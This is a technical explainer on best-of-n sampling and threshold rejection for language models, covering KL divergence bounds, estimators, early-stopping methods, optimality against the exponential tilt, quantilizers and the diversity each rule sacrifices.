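For years, papers quoted log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues, who trace the practice to the 2020 summarization project, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. OpenAI had stated it on the condition that the base distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. A language model's distribution consists entirely of point masses, so the condition never strictly holds.

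The error comes from treating ranks as continuous. An output with base probability π(y) takes up a whole interval of ranks, from a, the share of outputs that score lower, to b = a + π(y). Best-of-n returns it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so its density ratio is

$$\frac{b^n-a^n}{b-a}$$

which is the average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the interval. In the toy model with poor, good and excellent outputs, excellent ones occupy the ranks from 0.9 to 1. With n = 2, the continuous ratio 2u rises from 1.8 to 2 across that interval, and the true ratio is the average, 1.9. The KL divergence is the base-model average of w log w, a convex function of w, and replacing a varying ratio by its average can only lower the average of a convex function. For the toy model, the formula gives 0.193 nats, and the true value is 0.145.

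The gap can be far larger. Beirami and colleagues take a model with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The KL divergence is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log 2-h(2^{-n}),\qquad h(x)=-x\log x-(1-x)\log(1-x)$$

Since h is never negative, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, for any n. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing. The divergence levels off because best-of-n returns the better output almost every time after a few draws, so further draws change little. The win rate also levels off and never passes 0.75, because the base model produces the better output half the time too, which makes a tie. The expression n/(n + 1) would give 0.985 at n = 64.

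With more possible outputs, the divergence can stall and then rise again as n grows. In one of their examples, the best of five outputs has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n mostly returns the second-best output, which becomes about four times as likely as before. The divergence is then about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. It begins to rise again as n nears 10,000 and the best output starts to appear.

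The formula is nearly exact when every output's probability is much smaller than 1/n². Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With δ at one in a million and n = 64, the error is at most about 0.008 nats.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With 10,000 equally likely outputs and n = 100, the bound on the gap is almost 2 nats, but the actual gap is below 0.00001. The actual gap is so small because nδ is small, so the density ratio barely changes across the ranks that one output occupies.

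Long answers easily meet either condition. A 100-token answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ even if the model gives each token a probability of 0.8. Short factual answers meet neither condition, because a model may answer a question like "What is the capital of France?" in the same words most of the time.

The proof assumes that no two different outputs have the same reward, and ties can make the formula badly wrong even when every output is extremely rare. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the interval from a to b has to cover the whole group of tied outputs, and δ has to be the probability of the largest group. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* applies best-of-n to a fixed pool of summaries with human ratings, and for some of the expert ratings, 85% to 89% of the summaries share the top score. The KL divergence for those ratings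 can't exceed log(1/0.85), or 0.16 nats, however large n is.

Because the formula overstates the distance, published curves that plot reward or win rate against it make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

### Estimating the true distance

Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence for a real language model, because that would require the reward of every possible output. The base model's probability for the output that best-of-n returned is easy to compute, though. Calling it ε, Beirami and colleagues propose the estimate

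$$\hat D(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big[\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big]+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

The estimate treats the returned output as the best one, so that output fills the top ε of the ranks. The second term is its exact contribution to the divergence, and the first term applies the continuous formula to everything below it. The estimate reduces to log n − (n − 1)/n when nε is tiny and is close to log(1/ε) when nε is large. The true divergence also levels off at log(1/ε) if the returned output is the best. For the two-output example with n = 4, the estimate is 0.499 nats, between the true 0.459 and the formula's 0.636.

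The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that, on average, it is also never below the true divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases were consistent with it. A single estimate can be far off when it depends on whether a rare top output happens to be drawn, so it needs to be averaged over several runs.

They also tried it on Gemma 2 9B, an open model, with four hand-picked prompts. The reward was either the model's log probability of the answer or the answer's brevity. On prompts that allow little variety, such as the one about France, the old formula was already loose at around 20 draws, while the estimate was close to a tighter bound they had proved.

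This estimator is also inaccurate when rewards tie. If a unit test accepts a thousand-token program, ε is nearly zero and the estimate reduces to the old formula, even though all passing programs have the same reward. Counting how many draws share the top score would estimate the distance better.

Threshold rejection has a simpler estimator, also from Beirami and colleagues. If the filter accepts on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), which is 0 for acceptance on the first draw and 1.5 for the third. Its expected value is exactly log(1/p).

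### A second proof, and other measures of distance

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, reaches the same bound by a route that allows ties and infinitely many outputs:

1. Draw a number from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and convert it to a reward with a function T that never decreases. For a suitable T, the result has the same distribution as the reward of one base-model draw.
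2. Because T preserves order, the highest of n rewards is T applied to the highest of n exponential numbers. This is a standard fact about order statistics, the values of a sample sorted by size.
3. Applying the same function to two random quantities can't increase the KL divergence between them, a result known as the data processing inequality. The divergence between the best-of-n reward and an ordinary reward is therefore at most the divergence between the highest of n exponential numbers and a single one, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.
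4. Go from the reward back to an output by drawing at random among the outputs with that reward. This is again the same operation on both sides, so the bound survives.

The bound is exact if steps 3 and 4 both hold with equality. Step 3 does if T is one-to-one, which requires a continuous reward distribution without gaps, and step 4 does if no two outputs have the same reward.

The data processing inequality holds for many other measures of distance, so Mroueh uses the same argument to bound them too. These bounds all become equalities under the same conditions.

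| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| KL divergence with the two distributions swapped | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 58.8 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 1.29 | 31.3 |
| Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n + 1) | 0.40 | 1.51 |
| Rényi of order 2 | log(n²/(2n − 1)) | 0.83 | 3.47 |

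Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs. At n = 64 it is 0.92, because the total probability of the top 6% of outputs rises by 92 percentage points. Chi-squared is the variance of the density ratio under the base model, and it grows roughly in proportion to n, much faster than the KL divergence.

The swapped KL divergence, which averages over the base model's outputs, grows roughly linearly with n because best-of-n hardly ever returns many of those outputs. With n = 64 and no ties, the chance of returning anything from the bottom half by reward is 2⁻⁶⁴, and the divergence is 58.8 nats. For threshold rejection, the divergence is infinite whenever the threshold excludes any of the base model's outputs. Best-of-n is therefore milder by this measure, but 58.8 nats is so large that the difference has little practical meaning.

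### When the two rules coincide

The two-output example is a pass-or-fail reward with an acceptance rate of one half, and its ceiling of log 2 is exactly the KL divergence of threshold rejection at that rate. The same happens for any acceptance rate p, because with random tie-breaking the two rules differ only when all n draws fail. Writing π_fail for the base distribution conditioned on failing,

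$$\pi^{(n)}=\big[1-(1-p)^n\big]\,\pi_{\text{acc}}+(1-p)^n\,\pi_{\text{fail}}$$

The share of best-of-n outputs that fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks exponentially as n grows. The table compares the true KL divergence for two acceptance rates with the formula for rewards that never tie.

| n | No ties | Pass or fail, p = 0.5 | Pass or fail, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 | 0.217 |
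| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 1.416 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.693 | 2.291 |
| Limit as n grows | none | 0.693 | 2.303 |

With such a reward, generating all n outputs is wasteful unless they run in parallel, because a threshold filter capped at n draws has the same output distribution if it returns a failing draw when none pass. At p = 0.1 and n = 44, the filter makes 9.9 draws on average.

Sriraman and Block note that the choice between win rate and average reward also doesn't matter here. If a rule returns a passing output with probability P, its win rate is 1/2 + (P − p)/2, so win rate and average reward rise together.

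The two rules treat acceptable outputs differently once the reward grades them. Suppose the bar accepts the top 10% of outputs. Threshold rejection doesn't change the odds between the very best output and one that only just passes, and neither does best-of-n if the reward is pass or fail. If the reward splits the acceptable outputs into two equally likely grades, best-of-16 multiplies the odds in favour of the better output by 2.2, and best-of-64 by 26. With a continuous reward, the factors are 4.9 and about 760.

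The choice of scorer therefore partly determines how far best-of-n departs from threshold rejection. A program's reward might be 1 if it passes every test, or it might be the fraction of tests it passes. In both cases fully correct programs tie, so best-of-n doesn't change their relative probabilities. Adding a bonus for short code would break those ties. With a large n, even a tiny bonus would largely determine which correct program is selected, because best-of-n depends only on how the rewards are ordered.

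### Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-n spends as many tokens on hopeless candidates as on the winner. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, save part of that work by scoring answers before they are finished. Their method runs as follows:

1. Start far more answers than the GPU could hold in memory at full length.
2. When memory is nearly full, score every partial answer with the reward model.
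3. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction α, and continue the rest until memory fills up again.
4. Return the finished answer with the highest reward.

Step 3 applies a quantile threshold to partial answers, and step 4 applies best-of-n to those that pass. With α = 0 and a batch that fits in memory, the method is ordinary best-of-n.

Stopping low-scoring answers early works to the extent that early scores predict final ones. In one example, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to a single prompt and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer whose partial score was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and returned the same answer. That figure relies on hindsight, because the winner's partial score isn't known in advance.

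In the full experiments, the method ran on one GPU, which could hold 120 complete answers at a time. For Llama-3-8B with one of the reward models, ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the same reward, or about 1,900 to 3,800 answers per prompt. GPT-4-Turbo then compared answers from both methods with best-of-120 answers, for selections made with another reward model:

| Model | Win rate, speculative rejection (α = 0.5) | Win rate, best-of-3840 |
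|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.5% | 53.4% |

These results are mixed evidence that the method reproduces best-of-n, partly because the judge wasn't the reward model used for selection. Sun and colleagues attribute the smaller efficiency gain on the instruct model to its shorter answers, which allow fewer rounds of rejection.

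Early stopping changes the output distribution, because an answer that begins badly and ends well is less likely to be selected. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, notes that a rejected answer cannot be recovered. The resulting KL divergence has no exact formula, but the log n bound still applies, where n is the number of answers started. The bound holds because, even if the stopped answers had run to completion, the method would still be picking one of n independent draws.

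Later work applied early rejection to mathematical reasoning, where process reward models score each step of a solution. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that this reduced computation without lowering accuracy on three sets of problems, including AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students. With fewer than 32 candidates, dropping weak ones also improved accuracy by making room for new ones. With 32 or more, the search was already broad enough, and early rejection mainly saved computation.

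Partial scores also allow repeated selection within one answer. Blockwise best-of-n draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most the average number of blocks times (log n − (n − 1)/n). For a 500-token answer in blocks of 50 with n = 4, this bound is 6.4 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4 on whole answers, although both generate 2,000 tokens. Best-of-n on whole answers would need an n of about 1,600 to reach the same bound.

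## How much reward each rule gains for a given distance from the base model

Under either rule, stricter selection gives more reward but moves the outputs further from the base model. A fair comparison therefore needs to measure each rule against the highest average reward that any distribution can reach within a given KL divergence of the base model. The exponential tilt reaches that maximum.

### The best trade of reward against KL divergence

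Write r(y) for the reward of output y. The tilt is

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To prove that it is optimal, take any distribution P. Substituting the formula for the tilt into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_P[r]+\log Z$$

The same equation holds when P is the tilt itself, and then the left side is zero. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

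$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_P[r]=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_\beta)+\beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

If P is no further from the base model than the tilt is, neither term on the right can be negative. So P can't have a higher average reward than the tilt, and the two can be equal only if P is the tilt. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives the same optimum by convex optimisation, which applies because average reward is linear in the distribution and KL divergence is convex.

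*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) applies the equation in the other direction, using a rule's reward shortfall to bound its distance from the tilt. If a rule's KL divergence from the base model is no larger than the tilt's, and its reward is lower by ε, then its KL divergence from the tilt is at most ε/β nats. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 nats.

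The tilted distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence, so it represents what ideal training could achieve. Nobody can sample from it directly, because its normalizing constant Z is a sum over every possible output, whereas both selection rules need only samples from the base model and their reward scores.

If the base model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises their mean by σ²/β and leaves their spread unchanged. The KL divergence D is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2D). Mroueh proves that no rule can gain more than this when the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Doubling this maximum gain requires four times the KL divergence.

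The table gives each rule's reward gain in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed rewards. Each row uses the threshold and the tilt that give the same KL divergence from the base model as best-of-n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Threshold rejection | Best-of-n | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 2.14 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

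Best-of-n gets 91% to 93% of the possible gain, and threshold rejection gets 67% to 85%.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n as a tilt of the raw reward, with β set by n and σ. The derivation needs strong assumptions, and the approximation is rough even for normal rewards. The best of 64 normal rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.45σ, while a tilt would leave the standard deviation at σ. A tilt with the same mean therefore returns both very high and mediocre rewards more often than best-of-64 does.

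### What "near-optimal" means for best-of-n

Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n approaches the tilt as outputs get longer. They assumed that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, that the reward is a sum of per-token rewards, and that n = exp(mδ) for outputs of m tokens, where δ is a fixed number of nats per token. The proof has three steps:

1. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n, or mδ, so the fair comparison is with the tilt at mδ nats.
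2. As m grows, the token frequencies in the best of the n outputs converge to those of the tilt, so the two have the same reward per token in the limit.
3. A small shortfall in reward implies a small divergence from the tilt, by the result above.

The divergence between best-of-n and the tilt, divided by the output length m, goes to zero as m grows. The total divergence could still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than m. The required n quickly becomes impractical as δ increases. A 500-token output needs 148 draws at δ = 0.01 and about 5 × 10²¹ at δ = 0.1.

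*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) removes the least realistic assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. The same limit holds in this setting, where the reward is a sum over neighbouring positions.

Under the assumptions Yang and colleagues made, threshold rejection is asymptotically optimal in the same sense as best-of-n. A threshold that accepts the top 1/n of outputs has a KL divergence of exactly log n, and its reward per token approaches the same limit as that of best-of-n. Any difference between the two rules therefore has to come from finite lengths.

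Mroueh bounds the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted distribution for finite n when rewards lie in a fixed range, but the bound is too loose to be useful. For rewards spread evenly over a range of 1, the bound for best-of-4 is about 360,000 nats when the tilted distribution is log 4 nats from the base model, while the actual divergence is 0.42 nats.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also worked out when best-of-n and the tilt coincide exactly for a finite n. If rewards never tie, this happens only when the reward is

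$$r=b+s\log u$$

where u is the output's rank, b is any constant and s is any positive one. On this scale, halving an output's rank always lowers the reward by the same amount. The drop from the very best output to the median is as large as the drop from the median to the bottom quarter, so the scale separates bad outputs sharply and good ones hardly at all.

That condition may explain a result that Yang and colleagues called striking. With random base distributions and random rewards over more than 1,000 outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilt for every n up to 1,000. Their rewards were logarithms of random probabilities. If those probabilities came from numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward was almost exactly the logarithm of the output's rank plus a constant, which is the only scale on which best-of-n is optimal.

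Other scales can give a very different result. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) plots an example with three outputs, where the rarest has by far the highest reward. The table compares best-of-4 with the tilt at the same KL divergence, 0.425 nats.

| | Base model | Best-of-4 | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reward 0.016 | 0.750 | 0.316 | 0.466 |
| Probability of reward 0.164 | 0.200 | 0.498 | 0.193 |
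| Probability of reward 0.820 | 0.050 | 0.185 | 0.340 |
| Average reward | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.318 |
| Win rate | 0.500 | 0.723 | 0.671 |

Best-of-4 achieves only about two-thirds of the possible gain in average reward, because it moves most of the probability to the middle output, which ranks above 75% of draws but has only a slightly higher reward than the worst one. In the plot, best-of-n stays clearly below the optimal curve until n is around 50. Best-of-4 still has the higher win rate, because a win counts the same whether the margin is 0.1 or 0.8.

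Whether best-of-n is near-optimal depends on the reward scale and the measure of distance. It can achieve close to the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence from the base model, yet fall well short of the highest possible raw reward at that divergence.

With a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-n is exactly optimal for every n because, like a tilt, it changes only the odds of a pass. If 10% of draws pass, best-of-4 and the tilt with β = 0.645 both multiply those odds by 4.7. The uniqueness result doesn't apply here because it assumes no ties.

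### The comparison in ranks

There is a good argument for using ranks when a reward model is trained on human comparisons. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that preferences identify the reward only up to an order-preserving transformation, which changes the average raw reward but not the win rate. They also note that win rate is the wrong measure for rewards with an absolute scale, where a large improvement should count for more than a small one.

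When no scores tie, the win rate is the average rank of the returned outputs, so maximising it for a given KL divergence means tilting by the rank. With c = 1/β, Gui and colleagues derive the optimal density ratio at rank u, and with it the win rate W and KL divergence D:

$$w(u)=\frac{c\,e^{cu}}{e^c-1},\qquad W=\frac{1}{1-e^{-c}}-\frac{1}{c},\qquad D=cW-\log\frac{e^c-1}{c}$$

A filter that keeps the top fraction q returns outputs whose reward ranks are spread evenly between 1 − q and 1. Its win rate is therefore 1 − q/2, and its KL divergence is log(1/q). In the table, all three have the same KL divergence as best-of-n.

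| n | KL divergence (nats) | Fraction the threshold keeps | Win rate, threshold | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, optimal tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.529 | 0.735 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.160 | 0.920 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.042 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

Best-of-n is never more than one percentage point below the optimum, and by n = 16 the gap is about 0.01 points. The gap is small because best-of-n tilts by log u, the optimum tilts by u, and log u is almost the same as u − 1 near u = 1, where most of the returned outputs are.

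Threshold rejection is clearly worse by this measure. In the comparison with best-of-4, it gives every output in the top 53% a density ratio of 1.89 and removes all the others. The optimal ratio rises smoothly from 0.04 at the bottom to 4.95 at the top. Two small changes would improve the threshold's result:

- Shifting a little probability from outputs that barely pass to the best ones raises the win rate, and it hardly changes the KL divergence because all accepted outputs start with the same ratio.
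- Readmitting a few outputs from just below the bar costs little in win rate and lowers the KL divergence, because removing an output's last bit of probability is disproportionately expensive in KL terms.

As n grows, the difference in win rate becomes small, but threshold sampling at the same KL divergence still loses about 36% more often than best-of-n. At n = 64, threshold sampling loses 2.1% of comparisons with a fresh draw from the base model, while best-of-n loses 1.5%.

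The rules rank in the same order in the toy model with poor, good and excellent outputs, where ties are common. Removing the poor outputs gives a win rate of 0.65 at 0.357 nats. Best-of-3 gives a higher win rate, 0.683, at a smaller distance, 0.315 nats. The highest possible win rate at 0.357 nats is 0.702.

Beirami and colleagues also found that best-of-n has a better trade-off between reward and distance from the base model than the threshold, and is close to the optimum. They conjecture that ties and discrete outputs can never raise best-of-n above the curve for continuous ranks. Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates, is also nearly optimal when rewards are evenly spread, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

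These comparisons assume that KL divergence is the right measure of distance, which is debatable. Gui and colleagues trained models with several methods and found that average answer length varied widely in ways the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect. They argue that two models at the same KL divergence can behave very differently.

### Capping the density ratio instead

KL divergence is an average over the outputs a rule returns, so a small value doesn't stop one rare output from becoming far more likely. For example, a distribution with a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, the same as best-of-4, could return an output 6% of the time even if its base probability is one in a million. For a user worried about such cases, it makes more sense to cap the density ratio, so that no output can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base model. With a cap of 4, the rare output would appear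 at most four times in a million.

Threshold rejection is the best rule under a cap. The most probability that any output y can have is π(y)/q, so the way to maximise the average reward is to work down from the top:

1. Give the highest-scoring output its full allowance.
2. Do the same for the next highest, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Give every remaining output zero.

Any other distribution that respects the cap either has the same average reward or can be improved by moving probability from a lower-scoring output to a higher-scoring one. The procedure keeps the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution and gives every output in it the same density ratio, 1/q. This is threshold rejection with the threshold set at a quantile of the base model's rewards.

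The proof uses only the order of the rewards, so the same distribution is optimal for the raw reward, the rank or any other increasing function of the reward. The KL comparison is more complicated because it depends on which of these scales is used.

When several outputs tie at the threshold, the rule may need to accept only some of them, chosen at random. With q = 0.4 in the toy model, the top 40% consists of all the excellent outputs and half of the good ones, so the rule accepts every excellent output and accepts each good one with probability one half. It returns an excellent output 25% of the time and a good one 75% of the time.

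This rule is a quantilizer, which picks a random action from the top fraction q of some trusted distribution, such as the actions people are likely to take. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to AI systems that maximise a goal, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. Taylor was concerned that a stated goal may omit something people care about. For instance, a system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash along the way.

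Taylor's guarantee is about costs that nobody has specified. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. A q-quantilizer's average cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\qquad\text{for every cost function } c\ge 0$$

This condition is equivalent to the cap on the density ratio. If P(y) is at most π(y)/q for every output, multiplying both sides by c(y) and summing over outputs gives the inequality. If P exceeds the cap on some output, a cost that is positive on that output and zero everywhere else violates the inequality. The quantilizer therefore has the highest average reward of any rule that satisfies the cost guarantee.

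If the base model writes something harmful once in 10,000 outputs, keeping the top 10% can raise that rate to at most one in 1,000, even if the reward favours the harmful outputs. Best-of-10 has the same limit, because its density ratio never exceeds 10, but it gains less reward. The next table compares the rules at equal caps on the density ratio when no scores tie.

| Cap | Win rate, threshold | Win rate, best-of-n | KL divergence, threshold | KL divergence, best-of-n |
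|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.800 | 1.386 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.969 | 0.941 | 2.773 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.992 | 0.985 | 4.159 | 3.175 |

The order of the three rules is now reversed. At a cap of 4, the win rate is 0.875 for the threshold, 0.800 for best-of-4, and 0.765 for the tilt of ranks, which is the optimum for KL divergence. The tilt does worst because it reaches the cap only at the highest rank.

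The cap equals the average number of draws for both rules, so the table also compares them at equal computation. With an average of four draws per prompt, the threshold loses 12.5% of comparisons and best-of-4 loses 20%. Beirami and colleagues conclude that threshold rejection gains more reward for a given amount of computation and best-of-n gains more for a given KL divergence, and they suggest combining the two. The threshold's advantage depends on knowing the quantile for each prompt, which best-of-n doesn't require.

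The guarantee on expected harm has limits, which MIRI also mentions. It only limits harm relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if that distribution is already harmful. It is also of little use if ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low value. The guarantee weakens when the filter is applied repeatedly. If a filter keeps the top 10% of candidates for each reply in a ten-reply conversation, a particular sequence of replies can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. If each reply causes harm separately, total expected harm still rises at most tenfold. The 10¹⁰ factor matters when harm depends on a combination of replies that are each harmless alone.

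If the only aim is for every output to be acceptable, threshold rejection is also the best rule by KL divergence, because no other rule that meets this aim has a smaller divergence from the base model, as proved earlier.

### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both the cost and the strength of selection. Verdun and colleagues add a second. Their soft best-of-n works as follows:

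1. Draw n outputs independently from the base model and score them.
2. Return one of them at random, choosing output i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/β), where rᵢ is its reward.

The eight draws in the first section have rewards from 0.12 to 0.93. With β = 0.1, the rule returns the top output 64% of the time, the second-best (reward 0.81) 19% of the time and the third-best (reward 0.74) 10% of the time. With β = 1, it returns the top output 17% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from a uniformly random choice. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows without limit, it becomes equivalent to drawing one sample from the base model.

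If β stays fixed and n grows, the output distribution approaches the exponential tilt with the same β. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that soft best-of-n is within ε nats of the tilt (averaging over the tilt's outputs) whenever

$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{\log(1+4n\varepsilon)}$$

With 64 draws and ε = 0.1, β can be as low as 0.305, where the tilt multiplies the odds of a top-scoring output against a bottom-scoring one by about 27. Raising that factor to 1,000 under the same guarantee takes about 2,500 draws. A similar bound applies to reward, so if the tilt's highest possible density ratio is 10, the average reward of soft best-of-64 is at most 12% below the tilt's.

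The guarantee is conservative. The bound behind it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Verdun and colleagues argue that no faster rate holds in general, citing a two-output example. However, direct calculation for such an example shows that the divergence falls faster. With two equally likely outputs, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 0.91, the divergence is 0.035 nats for two draws, 0.0077 for four and 0.0017 for eight. The bound for eight draws is 0.031 nats.

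Soft best-of-n is most useful when the size of a reward difference matters. In the three-output example above, it can follow the optimal curve for raw reward, which best-of-n can't do with a small n, but it needs more draws. At 0.425 nats, the tilt makes the rarest output 6.8 times as likely as it is under the base model. Picking one of n draws can make an output at most n times as likely, so matching the tilt exactly would take at least seven draws. Best-of-n moves the same distance from the base model with four.

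## How much diversity each rule costs

KL divergence measures how far selection moves the output distribution from the base model's, but it doesn't show which variety is lost. Selection may make some outputs impossible and others so rare that users hardly ever see them. It may also concentrate probability on fewer outputs, so two people who ask the same question are more likely to get the same answer.

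Each loss has its own measure. The number of outputs with a probability above zero falls when outputs become impossible, and an output's density ratio shows how much rarer it has become. The chance that two independent draws match is the collision probability, and entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread overall:

$$C(P)=\sum_y P(y)^2,\qquad H(P)=-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

Entropy is log N nats when N outputs are equally likely, and it gives rare outputs more weight than the collision probability does.

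These measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on its own text. After nine rounds, a 13,000-word sample contained 24% fewer different words than before, but two words picked at random were only about half as likely to match. The model had lost rare words but used the common ones more evenly.

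### Two styles of answer

Suppose a base model answers a prompt in one style 90% of the time and in another 10% of the time, and both styles are acceptable. The table gives the rarer style's share of the returned outputs.

| Reward of the rarer style | Threshold that both styles clear | Threshold that keeps the top quarter | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slightly lower | 10% | 0% | 0.01% |
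| Unrelated to style | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Always higher | 10% | 40% | 34% |

Suppose the rarer of two styles makes up 10% of the model's outputs. If it always scores lower than the other style, best-of-4 returns it only when all four draws are in that style, which has probability 0.1⁴. If it always scores higher, best-of-4 returns it whenever at least one draw is in that style, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴. Since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, it almost eliminates the rarer style even when that style always scores only slightly lower.

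Best-of-n can also increase variety. The chance that two best-of-4 outputs share a style falls from 82% to 55% when the rarer style scores higher, and rises to 99.98% when the rarer style scores lower.

The threshold preserves the 90/10 split between the two styles only if it is low enough for both to pass. A threshold that keeps only the top quarter of outputs removes the lower-scoring style completely, so it reduces diversity even more than best-of-4 does.

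Real scorers seldom separate two styles perfectly. For a milder case, suppose that the rarer style makes up 20% of the lowest-scoring outputs, and that its share falls steadily to zero at the top. It is still 10% of outputs overall, and it beats a fresh draw a third of the time. Averaging its share over the ranks that best-of-n returns gives

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\cdot 0.2(1-u)\,du=\frac{0.2}{n+1}$$

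which is 4% for best-of-4 and 0.3% for best-of-64. A threshold that keeps the top fraction q leaves the style with a share of 0.1q, or 2.5% for the top quarter. With a bar that keeps the top 53%, which has the same KL divergence as best-of-4, the share is 5.3%. So the threshold is the gentler rule at equal distance from the base model, and best-of-n is gentler at an equal average number of draws.

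### Why only a lenient bar is gentle

A threshold never changes the odds between two outputs that pass, and it is tempting to conclude that it preserves diversity. A base model with N equally likely outputs shows why that doesn't follow. For any distribution P over those outputs,

$$H(P)=\log N-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)$$

so the entropy lost is exactly the KL divergence. Keeping the top quarter loses log 4, or 1.386 nats, while best-of-4 loses 0.636. Srivastava gives a similar example for single tokens, in which keeping 20 of 100 equally likely tokens costs 2.3 bits, or 1.6 nats.

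The table compares best-of-4 with three thresholds, assuming that N is large and no scores tie.

| | Top 95% | Top 53% | Top 25% | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that become impossible | 5% | 47% | 75% | none |
| Entropy lost (nats) | 0.051 | 0.636 | 1.386 | 0.636 |
| Collision probability, relative to the base model | 1.05 | 1.89 | 4 | 2.29 |
| Highest density ratio | 1.05 | 1.89 | 4 | 4 |

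Best-of-4 can still return any output the base model can produce, but the lowest-scoring quarter of the base model's outputs makes up only 0.4% of the returned ones. For most purposes, those outputs are effectively excluded.

A threshold that keeps the top 53% of outputs loses the same entropy as best-of-4, but neither rule is simply more diverse. The threshold removes almost half of the outputs, but two of its draws are less likely to match than two draws from best-of-4, because it doesn't favour the highest-reward outputs among those it keeps. A threshold that removes only the worst 5% reduces diversity very little on every measure.

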